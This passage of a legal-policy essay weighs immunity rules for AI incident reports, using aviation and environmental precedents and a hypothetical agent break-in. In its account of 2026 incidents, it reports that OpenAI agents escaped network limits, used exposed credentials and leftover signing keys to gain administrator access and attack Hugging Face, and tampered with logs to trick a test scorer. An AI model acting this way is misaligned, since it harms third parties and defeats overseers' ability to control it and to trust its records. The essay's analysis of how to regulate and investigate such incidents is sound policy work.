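Danish pilots used to file incident reports that journalists could request and prosecutors could use. In August 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and stopped prosecutors from bringing cases against people on the basis of their own reports. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75% in two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Nearly a quarter came from air traffic control, and many of those described types of incident that people hadn't reported before.

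Denmark changed three things at once, so the totals don't show how much each contributed to that impressive increase. The starting point was also unusually low. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the Danish aviation authority, explains that in 1997 a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal what was in the reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. If the 75% increase began from roughly that level, reporting returned to less than 90% of its earlier peak.

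So some of the increase was probably a recovery from the loss of confidentiality. But the increase lasted, and the authority received an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007. It also used the reports, for example in a campaign against runway incursions (when a plane or vehicle is on a runway and shouldn't be). Recorded incursions by private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, although those figures depend on people continuing to report.

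It is unclear how far the Danish immunity covered evidence found through a report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes it as immunity from any penalty related to an incident reported within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse, but also as a ban on punishing people "on the basis of information contained in reports submitted". Under the first description, a controller couldn't be penalized for a reported incident because of radar recordings. Under the second, a prosecutor might argue that the case rested on the recordings and not on the report.

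The Netherlands had the opposite experience. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a runway incursion at Schiphol airport, and incident reporting fell afterwards, according to Flight International. This supports the view that people report less when they fear prosecution. But most AI incident laws apply to companies, which may react differently from controllers and pilots worried about criminal records and their own careers.

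### Environmental audits

The environmental evidence is more relevant to AI developers because it concerns companies. In December 1995 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an Audit Policy for companies that find and disclose their own violations. EPA waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness if the company discovered the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected it within 60 days. A company that found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations or those that may cause serious harm.

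This discount doesn't limit the use of evidence, since a company has to cooperate with EPA throughout. Many companies wanted more protection. *Environmental Audits*, from the Independence Institute, a Colorado advocacy group, argues that federal agencies discouraged audits by insisting on the right to use the results in court. By 2000, 21 states had created an audit privilege, and some had also granted immunity. EPA opposed these state laws, partly because they made it harder for the public to get environmental information.

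In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999. More than 90% involved reporting and record-keeping, and the disclosed violations were minor compared with those that regulators found on their own. Companies may find paperwork errors cheaper to detect and fix. Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the more worrying possibility that some companies confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones.

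The policy's exclusions probably contributed too, because a company with a serious violation had less to gain by disclosing it. An AI safe harbour with similar exclusions might produce thousands of reports about missing log entries and very few about agents that broke into other companies' servers, so the number of reports would overstate the law's success.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the Audit Policy. A facility was more likely to disclose a violation if it had recently faced enforcement measures, and also if it had immunity for violations it disclosed. Both results fit the illustration, since enforcement makes silence riskier and immunity makes reporting less risky. The results also suggest that immunity shouldn't replace inspections.

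In a 2005 study of hazardous waste facilities, the economist Sarah Stafford found that federal and state self-policing policies had improved compliance. She later found that the policies generally made disclosure more likely. But her 2005 study measured only whether a facility had committed any violation, so a missing form counted as much as a toxic leak. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring total toxic emissions.

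The study followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, when some states introduced privilege or immunity and others didn't. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and government inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. The likely explanation is that limited protection persuades companies to look for problems, while sweeping immunity removes much of their reason to prevent them.

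Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing protection for evidence with protection for the event. It supports protecting evidence, but I would be reading too much into it if I treated privilege as derivative-use immunity.

 

The state privileges generally kept audit reports out of evidence, but they varied in breadth and didn't cover documents that other laws required. Guerrero and Innes don't separate laws that also protected evidence derived from the audit report from laws that protected only the report itself. States that adopted these laws may have differed from other states in ways the study couldn't fully control for.

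### Sharing under the 2015 cyber law

Legal protection doesn't guarantee that information sharing will continue. Companies have had liability protection for sharing cyber threat indicators since 2015. But in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

Much of this decline happened because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The agency wasn't sharing information to gain protection from lawsuits, so its departure is weak evidence of whether such protection works. Threat indicators also usually describe what an attacker did. A company that shares a malicious network address admits much less than a developer that reports a disabled filter, so it needs immunity for evidence derived from its report less.

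### Would developers become careless?

Environmental groups argued that self-policing laws let polluters go unpunished, and the same objection applies to AI. A developer that can escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it has less reason to prevent it.

The illustration suggests that wider immunity weakens deterrence more. Without any immunity, the developer stays silent and expects the incident to cost it $10 million. Protection for leads lowers that expected cost to $9 million, so the developer still has almost as much reason to be careful. Immunity for the event lowers it to $1 million. The loss of deterrence would be much greater if regulators were already likely to catch the developer, because even a silent developer would have expected to pay.

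Supporters of protection usually answer the objection by adding conditions and exclusions. For example, the agreement that Wei and Heim found covers only people who report their own near misses, and Senator Lummis's liability bill excludes recklessness.

GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, distinguishes negligence, in which someone fails to recognise a risk they should have seen, from recklessness, in which they consciously disregard an obvious one. It also describes a "substitution test" of whether another competent person with similar experience would have acted the same way in the circumstances. If most engineers on the team would have switched off a filter that kept breaking their training runs, the fault probably lies more with the developer's procedures than with the engineer who did.

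An exclusion for recklessness is sensible but awkward to combine with derivative-use immunity. Someone has to read the engineer's message to decide whether he was reckless, and the developer's report may be the only reason anyone knows the message exists. A judge could read the message privately first, as judges do under the criminal exception to the patient safety privilege.

The developer also has to guess beforehand whether the exclusion will apply. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of losing protection for leads, which would raise its chance of liability from 8% to 35%. Its overall chance of liability is then 13.4%, and reporting costs $14.4 million. It would stay silent unless the penalty for silence exceeded $44 million. A vague exclusion could therefore deter many of the reports that the immunity was supposed to bring in.

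### What happens to victims?

The company whose files the agent copied may be able to prove its loss, but it needs the engineer's message to prove that the developer was careless. If derivative-use immunity applied in private lawsuits, the company might lose its case so that the public could learn from the incident.

Defenders of immunity can reply that without it, the victim of a hidden incident would have had no report and no message. That is often true when the chance of discovery is 10%. The reply is less persuasive when the victim would have traced the intrusion anyway but can't prove it, or when the developer would have reported without immunity.

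A common compromise is to protect developers from regulators but not from victims, as American aviation rules do for pilots. Whether this produces reports depends on whether the developer mainly fears regulators or victims. Suppose private claims make up $80 million of the $100 million at stake. If the law protects leads only against regulators, the developer still has a 35% chance of paying the private claims, and reporting costs it $30.6 million on average. The penalty for silence would have to exceed $206 million to make reporting worthwhile. The compromise works much better for near misses, where there may be no victim with a claim.

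A legislature could instead make developers compensate victims in exchange for protection from penalties, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's idea of charging reporters a fixed price. But when the law protects leads, the developer in the illustration saves only $1 million by reporting, so it would refuse to pay more than that unless the law also penalized failure to report.

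Wei and Heim suggest that legislators settle whether plaintiffs can obtain incident reports. Legislators would still have to decide whether a plaintiff who has read a report can ask for the logs it mentions.

### Reporting in order to bury the evidence

If a developer expects an investigation, derivative-use immunity could tempt it to report every damaging fact it can find, so that it can challenge the evidence those facts lead to.

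Deadlines and timing rules can limit this tactic. EPA's Audit Policy, for instance, requires a company to come forward before the government or a plaintiff prompts it to. Regulators could keep dated records of what they already knew, as careful prosecutors do before a witness testifies under immunity. A legislature could also restrict the protection to evidence about the reported incident, so that a developer couldn't protect an unrelated price-fixing email by attaching it to a report.

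These measures work less well when the regulator knew nothing before the report arrived, which is also when the report is most valuable. A legislature could remove the problem by leaving all pre-existing records unprotected. Developers then couldn't shield a log by mentioning it in a report, but reporting would again cost the developer in the illustration $36 million, compared with $10 million for keeping quiet.

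## How would each rule decide the same AI incident?

Of the five main rules, only derivative-use immunity and transactional immunity would stop a regulator from using a developer's logs to fine the developer for an incident it reported. Attorney-client privilege, a sole-purpose clause and a bar on information "obtained solely through reporting" let the regulator use the logs. But if the logs reveal an older incident, derivative-use immunity protects the developer, while transactional immunity usually doesn't.

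### The case

To compare the rules, the running example needs some dates and a few more documents.

- **January 15:** An agent in a different training run gets into a university's server. The developer finds out that day and tells nobody.
- **February 12:** An engineer warns in a maintenance ticket that agents will get out if anyone turns off the outbound filter.
- **Friday, March 5:** With the filter off, an agent doing a coding test gets into a software firm's server and copies files.
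- **Saturday, March 6:** The firm notices the copying and saves its server records. It can't tell who was responsible.
- **Monday, March 8:** The developer discovers what happened. At its lawyer's request, staff write a timeline, which they use only to prepare the report.
- **Tuesday, March 9:** The firm complains to the regulator and hands over its records.
- **Wednesday, March 10:** The developer files its two-page report.
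- **Wednesday, March 17:** Having read the report, the regulator obtains the logs for the night of March 5. They contain the number of the February ticket. They also show that the agent used a password that another agent had left in a shared folder on January 15, which leads the regulator to the university.

Similar incidents happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, around May 26 an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The investigation also found that in May, agents in an unrelated project had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model found signing-key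 material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, provided the model isn't in production and wouldn't behave similarly if it were. A coding test isn't designed to make an agent break into a server, so the exclusion wouldn't apply.

The table shows whether the regulator could use each item to fine the developer. For the January incident, it shows whether the regulator could fine the developer for the incident itself. The table assumes that each rule applies alone and binds the regulator.

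| Item | Attorney-client privilege | Sole-purpose clause | "Solely obtained" bar | Derivative-use immunity | Transactional immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Yes | No | Only for facts the firm also supplied | No | No |
| The timeline | Probably not | No | Probably | No | No |
| The logs | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, unless the firm's complaint led to them | No |
| The February warning | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, unless the firm's complaint led to it | No |
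| The January incident | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, unless the firm's complaint led to it | Yes |
| The firm's server records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The hard cells

The "solely obtained" bar protects only part of the report because the firm had already told the regulator about the copying in its complaint, though not about the filter. If the firm had noticed nothing, the bar would have covered everything in the report.

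The timeline is a hard case because staff wrote it two days before the developer filed the report. It can still be derivative evidence, since the regulator knew to ask for it only after reading the report. The "solely obtained" bar probably wouldn't protect it, because the regulator would get it through a demand. CIRCIA avoids this result by combining the bar with a sole-purpose clause.

Whether the regulator can use the logs depends on how it reached them. The firm's records might include a network address that belongs to the developer. If an investigator who hadn't read the report traced that address and then asked for the logs, the logs would come from an independent source. In this case, the regulator read the report first. Under the test in *Kastigar*, it couldn't use the logs just by showing that it might have traced the address.

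The February warning is one step further from the report, but that makes no difference if the regulator found the ticket through the logs. It would matter if the engineer who wrote the warning had independently sent it to the regulator. The warning may be the most damaging item because it shows the developer knew about the danger.

Transactional immunity usually protects a developer more than derivative-use immunity does, but the January incident reverses that order. Transactional immunity covers the event that the developer reported, and the developer did not report the January incident. Derivative-use immunity covers any evidence the regulator found because of the report, even if it concerns a different incident. A developer with transactional immunity would therefore want to mention the January incident in its report, while one with derivative-use immunity might not need to.

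If H.R. 9477 had been in force, the developer would also face a penalty for not reporting the January incident by January 22. The maximum penalty would have reached $108 million by March 17. The bill's restrictions probably wouldn't prevent that penalty, even if they prevented one for the January break-in.

### What could a prosecutor use?

There is no AI case to draw on, but the government has prosecuted companies other than Mobil after they reported spills. Two more cases under the same statute show how much the outcome depends on whether prosecutors have evidence besides the report.

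In August 1972 coal tar from a Republic Steel plant spilled into the Mahoning River, and the company notified the Coast Guard. Prosecutors charged the company, acknowledging that their only basis was the notice and the investigation that followed it. The trial judge excluded all of that evidence and dismissed the case. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Republic Steel Corporation* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), but added that prosecutors could still charge a company that had reported a spill if they had other evidence.

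U.S. Steel had less success after an oil spill from its Homestead Works in 1971. The company argued that its notice entitled it to have the charges dismissed. The judge rejected this as too broad and ordered a hearing at which the government would have to prove that its evidence came neither from the notice nor from following it up (*United States v. United States Steel Corporation*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1972).

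A prosecutor in the March case would be closer to the second situation, because the firm had complained before the developer reported. The firm's records could help prove the break-in. But a computer-crime charge usually requires proof of intent, and the best evidence of what staff knew is in the ticket and the engineer's messages. If the prosecutor found those through the report, the developer could have them excluded.

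The "solely obtained" bar gives much less protection from prosecution. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which contains CIRCIA, the bar applies only to regulation and regulatory enforcement. A prosecutor could therefore use the report to find the logs, although the sole-purpose clause would keep the report itself out of court.

The spill immunity didn't protect companies from civil penalties. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Le Beouf Bros. Towing Co* (1976), the Fifth Circuit held that the government could seek both a penalty and forfeiture of the barges from a company that had reported its own spill. An AI law that copied the spill immunity would give the developer a strong defence against prosecutors but none against the regulator, which could use all six items.

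### What could the victim use?

The firm can sue using its own server records as evidence under any of the five rules, unless the transactional immunity extends to damages. Those records may show what the agent took without showing whose agent it was.

The firm may learn that without seeing the report, because under the October practices, developers should notify the victims of their agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably involved, a day before it told the public.

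Such a notice isn't a report to the regulator, so a rule that protects "reports" wouldn't necessarily cover it. The firm could read the notice, sue, and ask for the March 5 logs, even if the law barred plaintiffs from using anything derived from the report. If the developer also gave the firm its timeline, the timeline would no longer exist solely for the report.

If a legislature extended the immunity to notices, it would punish the firm for accepting a warning, which the firm needs in order to change its passwords and work out what it has lost. It seems better to leave notices unprotected, even though some developers will then write very short ones.

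### Why is AI evidence hard to trace?

After an AI incident, investigators may have almost no way to get evidence except through the developer. An agent's reasoning and the staff's discussions of it may exist only on the developer's systems, whereas a bank fraud leaves records with customers, other banks and accountants.

Even outside investigators depend on the developer. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that OpenAI set the period in scope as July 7 to 13. The May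 and June warnings fell outside that period.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour. Unlike investigating an oil spill, rerunning a model can create new evidence of the same behaviour. If a regulator reruns the agent because of the report and it breaks out again, the new transcript is derivative evidence, even though it didn't exist when the developer reported. But if an academic finds the same behaviour in a public version of the model, her transcript comes from an independent source.

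Suppose the developer overwrites its network logs after 30 days, and in May the regulator traces the address in the firm's records. The regulator now has an independent reason to request the March logs, but the only surviving copy is the one it obtained through the report. A strict derivative-use rule might exclude that copy because the regulator requested it before it had the independent reason.

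The agents may also interfere with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the test's scorer. An expert may therefore have to check the logs against other accounts of the incident. If she checks them against the developer's report, her opinion could be tainted even if the logs aren't, much as Oliver North's testimony affected witnesses whom prosecutors had found independently.

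Several agencies may investigate at once. Suppose the FTC is working from the firm's complaint while the Commerce Department has the report. Staff from both attend a meeting on Thursday, and on Friday the FTC demands the logs. The FTC might have demanded them even without the meeting, but it would struggle to prove that.

Federal agencies have good reasons to hold such meetings. One job of the Justice Department's new AI task force is to keep its investigations from interfering with each other, according to the National Law Review. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident will generally have to send it to CISA within 24 hours. Sharing reports helps officials respond quickly, but it also means more people might pass on a lead.

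### When someone else publishes first

A victim that publishes first can create a dated, independent account. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face analysed its logs of the attack before its July 16 disclosure, and that it used a Chinese open-weight model because Anthropic's models refused to process the attack commands in the logs.

Vague publications are less useful to a regulator that needs to prove what a victim knew before the developer reported. Hugging Face's first post placed the attack "earlier this week", and Fortune (2026) noted on July 24 that neither company had given an exact date. The victim's internal records may be better evidence than its blog.

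The two companies' knowledge also becomes harder to separate once they start working together. The Record reported that OpenAI said it would continue its investigation alongside Hugging Face. In late July, Hugging Face published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had provided only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A court applying derivative-use immunity might have to determine whether any of Hugging Face's account came from OpenAI.

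Developers can also create independent sources. OpenAI published its technical report in August, including the June alert and the advice to let the test continue. If a developer in the March case filed a protected report and then published a similar account, a plaintiff could read the public version and ask for the logs. H.R. 9477 wouldn't protect the separate publication. A legislature that wants developers to publish their findings should specify whether they lose immunity by doing so.

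### Keeping the sources separate

The easiest precaution is to seal and date the evidence the regulator already has. When the developer's report arrives on March 10, the office that receives it could first ask the enforcement staff to lodge a copy of their file, including the firm's complaint and server records, with a court or another independent custodian. The staff could also lodge a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A judge could later check that the regulator had the network address before it saw the report.

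Sealing shows what the regulator knew, but not why it acted. To show why, the regulator needs two separate teams. One would read reports and deal with immediate dangers, while the other would handle enforcement, working only from complaints, inspections and public sources. The teams would need different managers and separate access to files. The enforcement team should also record its reason for each demand at the time.

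Separate teams would be harder to maintain in AI than in many industries, because few officials can interpret an agent's logs and both teams would want those officials. A small agency could borrow an outside expert for its enforcement team. It would also have to accept that the enforcement team might miss some violations that the other team knows about.

Preservation duties are meant to keep logs from disappearing. The National Law Review summary of the October practices lists model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), test environments and network logs among the things to preserve as far as an investigation needs them. It also advises companies to reconcile preservation with their privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident.

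The duty to preserve evidence should begin when the developer discovers an incident, whether or not the developer reports it. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand how the agents had used that server to communicate, and the attack on Hugging Face came six days later. If developers had to preserve evidence only after filing a report, those that never reported could keep deleting it, and those that did could argue that the saved logs existed only because of the report.

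Congress has gone further for hazardous substances. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2018), people who had to notify EPA about certain storage sites may not, for 50 years, destroy the records EPA specifies, whether or not they gave the notice. An AI law could similarly require all frontier developers to keep outbound network logs for, say, two years and to allow regular inspections.

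An inspection could then give the regulator the March logs independently of the report, but only if the regulator set the schedule in advance or chose developers at random. If it read the report on March 10 and announced a "routine" inspection on March 11, a judge would have good reason to suspect that the report prompted the inspection.

### What a legislature has to decide

Suppose that on March 11 a clerk who hasn't seen the report starts tracing the address in the firm's records, but before he finishes, a colleague who has read the report demands the logs. A causal test based on how the regulator actually obtained the logs would exclude them, but one based on whether it would have obtained them anyway might admit them. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted the second approach for evidence that police obtain illegally. The second approach reduces the windfall for developers,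 but it also tempts officials to read the report and then construct an alternative route to the evidence. The first is safer if the aim is to make developers trust the immunity.

In the U.S. Steel case, the judge put the burden of proof on the government although the statute didn't mention it. A drafter shouldn't rely on every judge doing the same. One compromise would be to put the burden on the regulator unless it had sealed a complaint about the incident before the report arrived. If it had, the developer would have to show that the regulator used the report anyway.

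The statute should state separately whether it binds regulators, prosecutors, state officials and private plaintiffs, since *Le Beouf* shows how much depends on whether immunity covers civil cases. It should also state whether it protects employees and voluntary reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work in the breach. If the statute covered only required reports, it would not protect a developer who voluntarily reported an incident involving a model outside those rules.

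**Other violations.** If the immunity covers everything found through a report, the developer could escape a penalty for the January incident by reporting the March one. If it covers only the March incident, a developer with several unreported incidents has good reason not to report any of them. A compromise would give the developer a short period after filing, perhaps 14 days, to report other incidents and receive the same protection for them. H.R. 9477 already requires supplemental reports, but only about the incident in the original report.

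**False and late reports.** The hazardous-substance law still protects "information obtained by the exploitation of" a notice in criminal cases, except those for perjury or false statements. Someone who fails to give notice immediately or knowingly gives false information can go to prison for up to three years. The owner of a storage site who knowingly fails to notify EPA also loses certain defences and limits on liability. An AI law could similarly discourage silence by removing any liability shield from developers that hide an incident.

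Late reporters need some reason to come forward, and CIRCIA gives them one. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information before issuing a subpoena that can strip the company of its protection. The U.S. Code treats the company's answer to that request as if it had come through the normal reporting system.

**Orders and recalls.** A regulator that learns an AI agent is still copying files has to be able to stop it. The oil-spill provisions of the U.S. Code separate the power to stop harm from the power to punish it. The President can direct a private clean-up and, if necessary, have a vessel destroyed. A company that disobeys a removal order without sufficient cause faces a penalty of up to $25,000 a day or three times the costs the federal spill fund incurs as a result.

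The distinction is less clear for AI recalls. If the agent is already on sale, an order to withdraw it could cost the developer far more than a fine. The regulator should still be allowed to order a withdrawal while the same flaw puts other people at risk, and the order should end when the developer fixes the flaw. The regulator can penalise a developer that disobeys the order, because the disobedience happened after the report.

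Legislators should also define "regulate". CIRCIA lets reports inform new cybersecurity rules, but H.R. 9477 has no such provision. A developer could argue that the Commerce Department may not use the developer's report to write a rule that applies to that developer, even if the same filter has failed at every company.

### Two sample clauses

Neither of these clauses comes from a bill. They are illustrations of how a few words change the results. This is the narrow one:

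> *Illustrative narrow clause.* No one may introduce a report under this section, or a record created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a case for a civil or criminal penalty. This section does not limit the use of other records, including those found through the report.

This is the wide one:

> *Illustration of a wide clause.* No public authority may use a report under this section, or anything it finds directly or indirectly because of the report, to seek a civil or criminal penalty against the developer or its employees for the reported incident. The authority must prove that its evidence came from an independent source. This section does not protect a knowingly false report or limit an order to end a continuing danger.

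| Could the regulator use it? | Narrow clause | Wide clause |
|---|---|---|
| The report | No | No |
| The timeline | No | No |
| The logs | Yes | No, unless the firm's complaint led to them |
| The February warning | Yes | No, unless the firm's complaint led to it |
| The January incident | Yes | Yes |
| The firm's server records | Yes | Yes |

The narrow clause gives the same answers as the sole-purpose column of the first table. The clause's last sentence settles the question about leads that H.R. 9477 leaves open. A prosecutor would get the same answers as the regulator. The firm could use everything it obtained, including the report, because the clause covers only penalties.

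The wide clause gives the same results as the derivative-use column except for the January incident, which is unprotected because of the words "for the reported incident". Without those words, the developer could also keep the logs out of a case about January. The clause protects the engineer from a prosecutor who found his message through the report, even if he was reckless, so a legislature might want to add an exclusion for recklessness. The clause doesn't stop the firm from using derivative evidence. To do that, a drafter would have to extend the restriction to private claimants, and would then have to explain to the firm why it couldn't see the logs.
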